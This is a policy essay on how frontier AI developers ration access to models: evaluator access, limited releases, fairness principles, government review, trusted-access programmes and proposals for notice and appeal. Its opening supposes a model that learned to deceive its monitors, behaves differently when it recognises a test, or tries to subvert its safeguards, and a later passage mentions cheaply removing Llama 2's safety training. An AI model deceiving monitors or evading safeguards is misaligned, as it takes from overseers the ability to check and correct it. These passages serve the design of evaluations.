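The choice of material can also mislead an evaluator. Suppose a developer has carried out ten training runs, and in one of them the model learned to deceive its monitors. An evaluator who examines one run chosen at random has a 10% chance of seeing the bad one. If the developer knows which run it was and chooses the sample, the chance may be zero. OpenAI's choice of the largest run for METR is easier to defend, because that is an obvious place to look for new problems. But finding none there would reveal little about the company's other runs.

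Meta-transparency therefore answers the objection when readers are careful and the evaluator can identify the limits. It helps much less when people read only the headline, and it can't replace broad access to staff and records.

### When a report should say "no conclusion possible"

An evaluator should say that it can't reach a conclusion about a claim when it would expect much the same evidence whether the claim was true or false. The table uses the figures from the opening example to show how much we can learn from a clean result.

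| Chance of finding a real problem | Remaining risk after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

In the first row, the evaluation hasn't changed the risk, so "we found no problem" would be true but misleading. It would also be misleading if the evaluator can't tell which row applies. If its chance of finding a problem could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, the remaining risk could be anywhere from 10% to about 1%, and the evaluator should not pick a figure in between just to have a result.

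In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI accepts that nobody can test a model in every possible situation and that all measurements of alignment are proxies. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Some doubt therefore remains even with white-box access, and an evaluator that required certainty could never reach a conclusion. An evaluator that has examined most of the relevant records and checked how well its tests catch known problems can report a limited conclusion and give its reasons.

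The judgement should be made separately for each claim. Suppose Apollo does end up with the records of one training run and nothing else:

| Claim | What Apollo could report |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A conclusion about that run only |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | A limited conclusion if it can test versions from that run thoroughly, and otherwise none |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | No conclusion possible |
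| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it | A limited conclusion about reasoning during that run |

The third claim is about what models did after training, when employees used them for real work. Apollo would need the records of that use, because even a perfect study of one training run could not settle the claim.

However, if Apollo found a model trying to subvert its safeguards during the run, it could report this in full. It might not know how common the behaviour was, but it would have shown that the behaviour occurred.

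Redactions can also prevent an evaluator from showing readers everything it knows. OpenAI might ask Apollo to remove strong evidence for a conclusion because the evidence is confidential. Apollo could still give the conclusion, but it should add that readers can't check it. If a finding depends on a conversation with an employee, and OpenAI declines to confirm what the employee said, Apollo may have to leave the finding out. Its report should then describe the claim as unresolved and name the missing confirmation, since readers could otherwise assume that Apollo found no problem.

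## Who is let in, and on what grounds

A researcher deciding whether to accept restricted access compares having the model under those restrictions with not having it at all. When a developer admits some people and turns others away, she can also compare her access with what others were given. Even if she is no worse off than before, she may ask why a bank has the model and her university doesn't.

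### Four limited releases

Developers have chosen their early users in quite different ways.

| Release | Who could get in | Who chose | Number admitted | How long the limit lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organisations whose software many people depend on | Anthropic | About 50 at first, more from June | Since April; in November Mythos 5.2 still went only to vetted organisations |
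| GPT-Rosalind | Qualified life-science customers | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol preview | "Trusted partners" | OpenAI, with the US government | About 20 | 12 days, until the government cleared a wide launch |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Selected cybersecurity partners, testers and government users | Google | Unclear | 13 days, then open to paying users |

Glasswing's first partners used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code. They had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by early June, as Davison reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that the programme targets systems that affect more than 100 million users, and that it later gave access to a few Indian organisations without naming them.

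OpenAI grants access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research, based on the customer's own work. Admission to Glasswing depends instead on how many other people rely on the customer's organisation. A virology laboratory with excellent security might qualify for GPT-Rosalind but not for Glasswing, because nobody else runs its code.

Accounts differ on how much the government decided who got access to GPT-5.6 Sol. O'Brien reported that the Trump administration approved the customers. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), mentioned partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could simply mean that officials saw a list. OpenAI named none of the customers and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Neither OpenAI nor the government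 published criteria for applicants.

Google announced Argon on 30 September and gave it first to partners in its Fairwind Program, which serves vetted cybersecurity teams, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Fairwind had more than 650 partners in early September, but only some of them received Argon. On 13 October Google opened the model to developers, businesses and subscribers (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*). People on the free plan still couldn't use it, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Access therefore came to depend on ability to pay rather than trustworthiness. Business Today's *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Argon globally* reports one exception, an offer of six months' free access to Google's Antigravity development platform for 10,000 scientists.

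### Defenders first

The argument for admitting defenders first is that they protect people who never use the model. Suppose a developer can safely admit one more organisation this month. A research group would work faster with access, but a company whose software runs in 200 hospitals might fix a flaw that would have exposed all of them, without any hospital needing access itself.

The argument for giving defenders a head start justifies making other people wait, because the head start works only while attackers don't have the model. A developer that can't tell attackers from ordinary customers has to delay both. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, calls the delay an "adaptation window". During this window, Google prioritizes governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power networks, and technology platforms that many other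 businesses build on.

According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company checks an applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners may give the cybersecurity model only to their internal security teams, must track who uses it, and can't share or resell access.

An access list meant for defenders can still leave out people who defend others. An organisation applies to Fairwind through its Google Cloud account team, so existing customers have an easier route than a volunteer who maintains widely used free software. Governments may also have mixed motives. Leicht suggests in *Cut Off* that an intelligence agency with a secret stock of software flaws would want to know which of them a new model can find, so that the agency could exploit those flaws before anyone fixed them.

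The argument also weakens as defenders finish their repairs. It supports a delay of weeks for a model that finds software flaws, if the software's owners can fix them in that time. It is weaker support for keeping a biologist out for months, unless someone is using those months to build defences against biological threats.

### Equal treatment

Supporters of equal treatment worry that an early advantage grows. A laboratory with a better model publishes more, so it attracts more money and staff, which help it publish even more.

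Example:

Two equally good laboratories split a research fund 50:50. Each year the funder divides the money in proportion to the previous year's results. One laboratory gets a frontier model that raises its results by 20% for the same money. Its share of the fund is then:

- 54.5% after one year;
- 63% after three years;
- 71% after five years.

If the other laboratory gets the same model after one year, the two are equally productive from then on. But the funding split stays permanently at 54.5 to 45.5, because the funder keeps rewarding the results that the extra money paid for.

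The length of the head start matters a lot. If the first laboratory had the model for only 13 days longer, as with Argon, the split would move to about 50.2 to 49.8, and few people would give up much security to prevent that. Mythos-class access for security work has been limited since April, so the principle of equal treatment matters more in that case.

A developer can treat applicants equally without admitting all of them. If there are 50 places and 500 equally suitable applicants, it could draw lots or rotate the places. A lottery would at least stop it from giving every place to its best customers. Places can be scarce even when a model is harmless because, as Leicht points out, each additional user takes up expensive computing power, unlike an extra user of ordinary software.

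### Priority to those with the fewest alternatives

A developer could instead give places to those who would have the least without one. With the frontier model, a large drug company that already has specialised software might go from 180 units of work to 200, while a small university laboratory might go from 100 to 170. The place would do more good at the laboratory, which gains 70 units compared with the company's 20.

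The choice is harder when the better-off applicant would also gain more. Suppose the company would gain 100 and the laboratory still 70. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit described the Priority View, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, the laboratory's gain of 70 could matter more than the company's gain of 100.

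None of the four releases used this test, since none of the stated criteria depends on what an applicant would use instead. One practical reason is that the applicants with the fewest alternatives may also have the weakest security. A small laboratory without a security team is an easier target for account theft. A developer could address this by paying for the security, or by letting small laboratories use the model through a better-protected institution.

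The principle can also support defenders. A hospital that can't hire security specialists has fewer alternatives than a technology company that employs hundreds. If Glasswing's partners fix only their own products, the hospital benefits when it uses those products, but not when its weak point is software that no partner makes.

### No access for anyone until everyone can have it

Some people would rather nobody had access to a model until everybody did. Such a rule would stop early users from gaining a lead and prevent anyone from choosing favourites. It would also give large companies, such as banks, a strong reason to campaign for wider release, which they have little reason to do once they have the model themselves.

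Parfit's levelling-down objection is the main difficulty for the view that equality is good in itself. On that view, a change that makes some people worse off and nobody better off is an improvement in one respect if it reduces inequality. In Parfit's example, blinding everyone who can see would count as in one way a change for the better, though it would not help anyone who is blind.

Suppose 100 laboratories study different diseases and a developer can safely admit 20 of them. Access raises each admitted laboratory's output from 100 units of work to 170. If the developer admitted none, those 20 laboratories would produce 1,400 fewer units in total, the other 80 would still produce 100 each, and patients would also be worse off. When the June 2026 suspension took Fable 5 offline for everybody, people who had never had access gained nothing unless the suspension made them safer.

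Giving some people access often makes those left out worse off, contrary to what the levelling-down objection assumes. Suppose two laboratories compete for one grant and each has a 50% chance. If a frontier model raises one laboratory's chance to 70%, the other's falls to 30%. Withholding the model from both would benefit the second laboratory by restoring its chance to 50%, so the objection doesn't apply.

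Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift discuss positional goods in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006). A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on how much of it other people have. A degree, for instance, is worth less in a job market where more applicants have one.

The harm is greater when access gives one person or organisation power over another. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines the US government treating the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and refusing access to its Democratic counterpart. The Democrats would have the same tools as before but a worse chance of winning. Similarly, a company that can find flaws in other organisations' systems has power over them even if it never exploits those flaws, because they have to rely on its restraint.

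Withholding a model from both sides is usually worse than giving it to both. If two equally matched laboratories competing for a grant both had the model, each would still have a 50% chance of winning, and both would do better research. Withholding it from everyone makes sense only if wide access is impossible or too dangerous, and if restricted access would harm the people left out more than it would help the people let in.

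Suppose access benefits one company by 70 and harms each of its rivals by 30. Partial access then does more good than harm if the company has two rivals, but not if it has three. Counting the benefit to people the company protects could reverse the result again. The case for "everyone or no one" is therefore weak for Glasswing and stronger for the GPT-5.6 Sol preview, where about 20 unnamed customers could use a new model for their own business while their competitors waited.

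### The gap between laboratory staff and outsiders

A developer's own employees are the first to use any model. In mid-2026, the researcher who began the online discussion about blocked safety work argued that the gap between these insiders and everyone else could become very large, and was mainly concerned about outside safety researchers and auditors. If insiders work many times faster with AI help, outsiders with an older model may be unable to check what the insiders build.

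To show how much a delay could slow software research, the researcher used projections of how many times faster that research would go with each group's best model. The projections come from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI development that assumes extremely fast progress in 2028 and 2029.

| Projected date | Insiders | Outsiders, 3 months behind | Outsiders, 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
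| June 2028 | 2.8 | About 2 | About 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

Outsiders who are three months behind work at about 70% of the insiders' speed in the first row and about 5% in the last. A delay that hardly matters today could therefore matter a great deal if progress became this fast. The researcher expected the table to overstate the gap, because AI would probably speed up outsiders' policy and strategy work less than it speeds up software work.

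The researcher thought these delays had put outsiders at little disadvantage before Mythos, since each new model was only slightly better than the last. In late June the researcher also thought it plausible that this would be the last generation of models to reach the public. That fear has not come true so far, since Fable 5 returned on 1 July and Google opened Argon to paying users in October.

Outsiders find it hard to prepare for future restrictions because the criteria keep changing. An organisation that spent early 2026 improving its security to qualify for the best models would have found that Glasswing's criterion was critical software instead. In June, nationality became a criterion. Some schemes relaxed the cybersecurity filters for vetted users, but one participant in the discussion knew of none that relaxed the filters on AI development.

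Developers have reasons for caution, since each new user could leak a secret or lose a password. One participant in a discussion of this risk replied that it would be small if there were, say, one outsider with access for every five employees who already had it. Another saw a benefit in keeping the strongest models from the public, as a step towards an eventual pause in AI development, but agreed that safety organisations should have access to them.

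### Howard's proposal to restrict the leading laboratory

Jeremy Howard responded to Fable 5's limit on AI research by proposing that only the leading laboratory be barred from using its best model for that work. The argument for this rule is that such a model helps its owner build a better one, which speeds up the research further.

Example:

A laboratory is six months ahead of its rivals, and its model doubles the speed of AI research.

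- **Only the leader uses it.** After a year the leader has made two years' worth of progress and its rivals one. Its lead has grown from 6 months to 18.
- **Everyone uses it.** All of them make two years' worth of progress, and the lead stays at 6 months.
- **Everyone except the leader uses it.** The rivals catch up after six months. If one of them then builds the best model, the rule applies to that laboratory instead.

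People who fear a concentration of power will like the third outcome best. But the rule would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't see how a laboratory uses its own model. A company could also avoid the rule by keeping its strongest model secret, which would widen the gap between insiders and outsiders. Different tests rank different models first, so companies would argue about who was leading.

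Anthropic would probably object that the model could speed up developers with weaker safeguards, which is the reason it gave for its own limit. Howard's rule would give those developers the best available tool and hold back a competitor that may be more careful. A leader that sees its rivals catching up may also spend less on safety. The leader's safety researchers need strong models too, so the rule would need an exception for them, which the leader might stretch to cover much of its other work.

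A milder rule would let a laboratory use its best model for AI research only if vetted outsiders could do the same. This would keep the laboratory's lead from growing without giving that lead to someone else. Anthropic's version 5.2, which was built with weaker AI-research skills, is a small step toward this if the company's own staff use the same version, though they may well have other versions.

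### Government approval of releases

The US government became involved in choosing users through Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. It also set up a voluntary framework for developers to submit a model for up to 30 days of government review before release.

The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued in June that the administration couldn't lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from Congress. But ten days after the order, the government used export controls against Anthropic, and two weeks later OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 8 July, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American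 Progress.

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, although none does alone. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the same argument in June. Its author had predicted such a system when Trump signed the order. OpenAI could in theory have refused the government's request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

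The government has a serious case for reviewing models. Developers themselves warned that Mythos could help attackers, and officials may know about threats they can't discuss in public. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praises the plan for a benchmark that measures when a model has become dangerous. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos, and that a president may need temporary power to restrict a model. It objects to a power with no published rules, disclosure or court review.

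The framework was ready by its deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose what it contained or who had seen it (Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unclear:

- which models it covers;
- who has access to the framework itself;
- whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

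The last question matters in practice because UK AISI reportedly lost early access to three models in September. Companies that want early access also face uncertainty. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the government's "trusted partner" programme as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America.

It's also unclear what should trigger a review. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* considers a threshold based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure. But a developer can stay just under the threshold, or make a model much more capable afterwards with cheap extra training. The article recommends using any such threshold only as a first screen, alongside tests of what the model can do and checks for later changes.

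Later agreements have not settled who gets access. In October, Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reported that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, had warned that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that didn't "cooperate". Cato, a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody had defined what cooperation required. On 3 December the task force met the companies that had signed the White House Accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments concern safety inside the companies, and the White House announced nothing about how it would choose early users.

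### Countries outside the United States

The US government may decide when a hospital in Lyon or Nairobi can use a model, but the hospital has no say in who governs the US. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, accepts that powerful models deserve some attention from security services, but objects that a small group now decides who may use them, on terms that other people can't see. It contrasts the classified US threshold with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to models but sets out their powers in a published law.

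The June suspension showed allied governments that their citizens could lose a model overnight. RUSI describes several responses. The European Commission has proposed measures to build up Europe's own computing infrastructure, and a group of British companies plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Other countries may turn to open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A US restriction meant to protect an American lead could therefore send users to Chinese developers.

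These alternatives may not be good enough for every purpose. Leicht argues that a country needs the best models where it competes with rivals or defends itself against attackers who have them. He expects access to become scarcer because of security fears, a shortage of computing power and growing US government involvement. He also fears that Washington would use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade talks.

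His main proposal is for a US ally to offer American companies cheap energy and good terms for building data centres, in return for a contract that guarantees access to frontier models. Companies that broke the contract could lose the electricity supply to their expensive data centres. They would also have a reason to lobby against any attempt by the US government to cut off the country's access. A rich country with spare energy might manage this, but a poor country with an unreliable power grid has less to offer and may also have the fewest alternatives.

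## What a fair policy for partial access would contain

Health insurers have long refused to pay for treatments that would help some of their patients, and people disagree about which refusals are right. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin argued that this disagreement is permanent, so insurers need a process that even the patients they turn down can accept as fair. They called their proposal accountability for reasonableness. Its four conditions apply quite easily to AI models.

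| Condition | For a health insurer | For an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Publish coverage decisions and the reasons for them | Publish what it blocks, for whom and why |
| Relevance | Use only reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, such as evidence that a treatment works | Consider how dangerous a request is, and ignore whether the user might become a competitor |
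| Revision and appeal | Let patients challenge a refusal, and change the rule when new evidence appears | Let researchers do the same |
| Enforcement | Accept some outside check that the other conditions are met | Accept the same |

Daniels and Sabin compared insurers' published reasons to case law, because an insurer that has explained one decision must decide similar cases the same way or say what has changed. Similarly, a developer that gives one vaccine laboratory access would have to explain why it refuses another.

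A company can't use the four conditions to judge how dangerous a question about a virus is, so it could meet them all and still block too much. Publishing the rules is also riskier for a developer than for an insurer, because attackers read the developer's rules too.

### Expanded access to unapproved drugs

In the United States, expanded access lets some patients outside clinical trials take a drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hasn't approved. The patient must have a serious or life-threatening illness and no satisfactory alternative. The possible benefit must justify the risk, and the treatment must not interfere with the trials that would show whether the drug works.

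For a single patient, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The doctor asks the manufacturer for the drug. The manufacturer may refuse, and the FDA can't overrule it.
2. The doctor applies to the FDA, an ethics board reviews the plan, and the patient consents.
3. Treatment can start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects, or sooner if it agrees. In an emergency the FDA can agree by telephone, and the doctor sends the paperwork within 15 working days.
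4. Permission normally covers one course of treatment, and the doctor reports the results afterwards.

Since 2016, US law has also required manufacturers of such drugs to publish how to request them and how soon to expect an acknowledgement. The FDA says it authorises more than 99% of the requests it receives, though this figure excludes patients whom manufacturers had already turned away.

AI developers could copy several of these rules. The FDA is separate from the drug's maker, works to a deadline, and grants permission that ends on a known date.

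The comparison fails on who gets hurt. A patient who takes an unapproved drug bears most of the risk and agrees to it, but someone who misuses a model harms people who never agreed to the risk. Attackers can also read the admission criteria and disguise themselves to meet them, while a disease doesn't adapt to the rules for drug access. This matters particularly for the deadline rule, which lets treatment go ahead if the FDA doesn't respond within 30 days. If an AI developer used the same rule, attackers could submit thousands of applications and wait for some to pass the deadline unread.

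### Two proposals from 2026

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose sorting AI systems into three tiers, each with its own conditions of access.

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously | Yes |
| Exploration | Research and development | Registered users, with more checks as capability rises | Sometimes |
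| Frontier | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations, for vetted purposes | No |

A system's tier would depend on its capability, how independently it acts, the field it works in, its declared use, and its safety record. If these factors pointed to different tiers, the highest would apply, so a developer couldn't get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it a tutor.

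The biggest change would be to have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers and oversee access to them, as Toh and Jain recommend. At present developers mostly make these decisions themselves. With independent oversight, a biologist who thinks her field has been treated too strictly could complain to someone other than the developer.

But the frontier tier could be stricter than current practice. Fable 5.2 is on general sale, and if regulators put it in that tier, programmers and mathematicians would need vetting for work that nobody considers dangerous. Regulators would also have to decide whether Fable and Mythos count as one system, since they share weights, or as two, since their filters differ. Giving each system a single tier works poorly when the same model is safe for geometry but risky for virology.

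The ban on downloadable frontier weights would also remove an alternative that some researchers now rely on. Toh and Jain defend the ban by citing earlier work in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 in computing.

The second proposal concerns outside evaluators. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published by RUSI, present an Access–Risk Matrix. It lists six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure, against seven security risks:

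- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- manipulation of the model;
- bypassing of its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen credentials;
- access that persists after it should have ended.

Each combination has an indicative severity rating. The paper then matches the risks with technical, procedural or contractual controls and assigns each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

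A developer that used the matrix would have to justify refusing an evaluator by naming one of the 42 combinations and explaining why the matching controls weren't enough, instead of citing "security" in general. The ratings are expert judgements from three workshops in late 2025. Staff from frontier laboratories took part, and Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues call the matrix a living contribution and limit its scope to independent evaluators of closed models, so it would help an evaluator such as METR more than it would help a biologist.

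### The programmes that exist

Developers already run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a model with some safeguards removed. The most detailed published rules are for cybersecurity. OpenAI launched two tiers on 10 August 2026, when many defenders were facing high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic divided its scheme into three tiers that October.

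| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Target of two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Target of two weeks, but running late |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Testing systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | No target |
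| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work | Organisations and individuals | No fixed time |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Businesses and other enterprises | No fixed time |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the evidence applicants need for each tier. An individual researcher can join the Defense tier with a government identity document and, if asked, a live photograph. A testing firm that wants the Red Team tier can show a recognised accreditation. A small firm without one can instead show that it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and has recently worked for a client. An applicant who asks for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower tier while the review continues.

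OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". An individual needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key to get Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI says doesn't loosen the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra. Only users in an organisation with Daybreak Red can get looser safeguards.

The biology schemes are less open. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets professionals use Mythos with filters designed for research and development, while all the model's other safeguards stay on. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to some US organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more partners in the US and abroad.

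Developers can make exceptions for individual projects. When Anthropic offered grants for rare-disease research in the summer, it said that projects likely to trigger the biology filters might be eligible for exemptions.

OpenAI asks biology applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and to show that the research fits their institution's mission. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is limited to select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. In describing the program, OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with good purposes.

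### The Daybreak withdrawals of August 2026

On 19 August 2026, several vetted security researchers found that they had lost their Daybreak Blue access. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one said he had been approved on 11 August, and another had used the programme for more than a month. Several said they had received no warning and that the website invited them to start verification again as if they had never done it.

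OpenAI then posted that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users" and that it had emailed them a way to verify again. On its help page, OpenAI wrote that it had corrected an issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologised, writing "This was our error", but warned that reapplying did not guarantee renewed access.

Reapplying didn't work for some users. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) is one user's account of reapplying as instructed and learning that he was ineligible. He says support staff told him they could neither restore his earlier approval nor change the new result. Another user reported that the site stopped letting him try after three failed attempts. Nobody has verified these accounts, and people whose second attempt succeeded had little reason to post.

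OpenAI's explanation doesn't make clear what the error was. The company may have approved people who didn't meet its criteria, which would have given it grounds to check them again. Or a fault may have removed people who did meet the criteria, and OpenAI should then have restored their access without a new application. The wording on the help page fits the first possibility slightly better. Rejected users couldn't tell which had happened to them, so they didn't know whether they were entitled to the access they lost.

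He also had no way to challenge the result. According to the help page in August, verification did not support retries or appeals. An OpenAI representative gave a security researcher the same answer in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. The researcher said that Anthropic had verified him immediately, that OpenAI had approved a colleague on his team, and that the website kept prompting him to try again.

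By late November OpenAI had changed this a little. Its system sometimes offers another attempt, but OpenAI still says that support staff can't override a decision or describe the checks behind it. Judged by Daniels and Sabin's conditions, OpenAI was fairly open that there had been a mistake, but it gave affected users no reasons and no appeal.

The nine clauses that follow would fill such gaps. The deadlines and figures in them are suggestions, and each clause has a cost.

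### Notice and a published scope

Whenever a limit changes or blocks an answer, the developer should tell the user so, along with which model answered and the limit's broad category. Anthropic's fallback already does most of this, although some refusals don't include a category.

Telling users when a filter has been triggered helps attackers probe it, which was Anthropic's original reason for hiding one. A reasonable compromise is to name the category but not the words or patterns that triggered the filter. If someone keeps probing, the developer can investigate the account without announcing it, as banks do with suspicious customers. The developer should not secretly give that user worse answers, because the user may be a researcher the filter flagged by mistake.

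The second clause is a published scope, a list of what each tier of users can and can't do. Anthropic's cybersecurity page is a good example. It describes the permitted work in each tier and names activities that the company forbids in every tier, such as extortion and election interference. A phrase like "frontier LLM development" on its own gives researchers too little to plan with.

An attacker can also use a precise scope to learn which topics to disguise. The developer can reduce this problem by publishing clear examples of what falls inside and outside the scope, and keeping borderline cases for its reviewers. Some honest researchers will still be unsure whether their work is in scope, so they need a way to ask before they start a project.

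### Error rates by field

The developer should publish how often its filters block harmless requests in each field, or at least in those the filters affect heavily. Anthropic has mostly published relative improvements, but an 85% reduction could mean that the share of harmless requests blocked fell from 100% to 15%, or from 20% to 3%. A biologist might reasonably buy a subscription in the second case and not in the first.

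Measuring the rate doesn't require a very large sample. If the true rate in a field is about 5%, reviewers would need a random sample of roughly 1,800 harmless requests to estimate it to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Agreeing on what counts as harmless is harder, because Anthropic doesn't count a block on legitimate dual-use research as an error. Publishing two figures would solve this: one for requests the company blocked by mistake, and one for all blocked requests that outside experts in the field judged to have a legitimate purpose.

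Detailed rates could show attackers which fields have the weakest filters. The developer could instead publish ranges, such as "between 5% and 20%", and update them every three months. Such ranges are precise enough for a laboratory choosing its tools.

### Verification matched to risk

A developer should ask for more evidence when the access could do more harm, and loosen the filters for people who pass the check. The earlier base-rate example shows why it should do both.

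Example:

When 1 request in 10,000 was harmful, the filter produced about 200 false flags for each true one. Suppose vetting removes nine out of ten harmful requests, so that only 1 request in 100,000 is harmful. The same filter then produces about 2,000 false flags for each true one. For the filter to be justified, a harmful request must do ten times as much damage as before.

Vetted users should get a narrower filter for most dual-use work, because the damage won't be very large. Some blocks should stay in place even for these users on work that could start an epidemic, because the damage there might be.

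Verification takes time and requires applicants to give up some privacy, and large organisations find it easier. A bank has security certificates ready to send, but a small institute may have to pay for its first one. Anthropic accepts alternative evidence from small testing firms, which is a good way to deal with this. A biology laboratory could offer a letter from its biosafety committee or use the model through a larger institution's protected system.

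Vetted accounts are also worth stealing. This justifies OpenAI's requirement for a physical key, even though it is a nuisance.

### Reasons and a timed appeal

A researcher who is refused access, or whose work a filter repeatedly blocks, should get a reason and be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days with stronger evidence. This helps people who sent the wrong document, but it does little for someone who thinks the company applied the wrong rule.

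Appeals take up experts' time. If 1,000 biologists each appeal twice a month and each appeal takes half an hour, the developer needs about seven full-time reviewers who understand biology. It could reduce that workload by letting software check simple mistakes within a day and by limiting each person to a few human reviews a month. A target of 15 working days for the human review would be slower than Anthropic's targets for new cybersecurity applicants, but still useful to someone planning a year's work.

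A dishonest applicant can also use the reviewer's reasons to learn what to change. The reviewer should therefore name the danger ("this could help a virus escape a vaccine") without revealing which part of the application caused concern.

The developer needs a rule for appeals it doesn't decide by the deadline. It can't grant them automatically, as the FDA's 30-day rule does for treatments, because of the risk to other people. But the deadline is worthless if missing it has no consequence. Overdue appeals could go to an outside panel at the developer's expense, which would give the developer a reason to decide on time.

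### Notice before withdrawal

Users should get 30 days' notice before they lose access, along with the reason. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw cybersecurity access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The company has good reason for this, since an attacker given 30 days' notice could continue attacking until access ended.

The clause therefore needs an exception for suspected misuse. The developer could then suspend the user immediately, give a general reason within two days and start the appeal at once. It should use the exception only against a user it specifically suspects. In August OpenAI could have left people on Daybreak Blue while it rechecked them, or moved them to standard safeguards for a stated period and restored everyone who passed. If the company believed some were dangerous, it could have suspended those accounts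 and said so.

A government order, like the one that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, is harder to address because no customer contract could have prevented it. A developer can still promise to publish as much of the order as the law allows, keep older models running and let users export their work.

### Protection for research on the limits

Researchers who test a company's filters may break its terms of service and be sued or banned. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people for good-faith safety research that follows its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for that research. Researchers need both, because a company that never sues can still stop a study by closing the account.

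Attackers will claim to be researchers, so a developer can limit the protection to people who register a study beforehand, don't touch other users' data, and report serious flaws privately before they publish. An independent reviewer should decide who qualifies, since a company may be tempted to reject its critics. The promise binds only the company, so a public prosecutor could still bring a case.

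A related clause would let all users publish the limits they met. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI gives it a similar right, and an ordinary biologist should be able to write in a paper that a filter blocked part of her analysis. Publishing her exact questions might help others probe the filter, so she could publish the topic, date, model version and number of blocks immediately and withhold the exact wording for 90 days while the developer checks it.

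### An expiry date and an outside check

Each restriction should end after six months unless the developer publishes a reason to renew it, because the danger it addresses changes over time. A filter that stops a model from finding software flaws does less good once defenders have fixed those flaws, or once open-weight models can find them too. Without an end date, a temporary limit can stay in place because nobody has the job of removing it.

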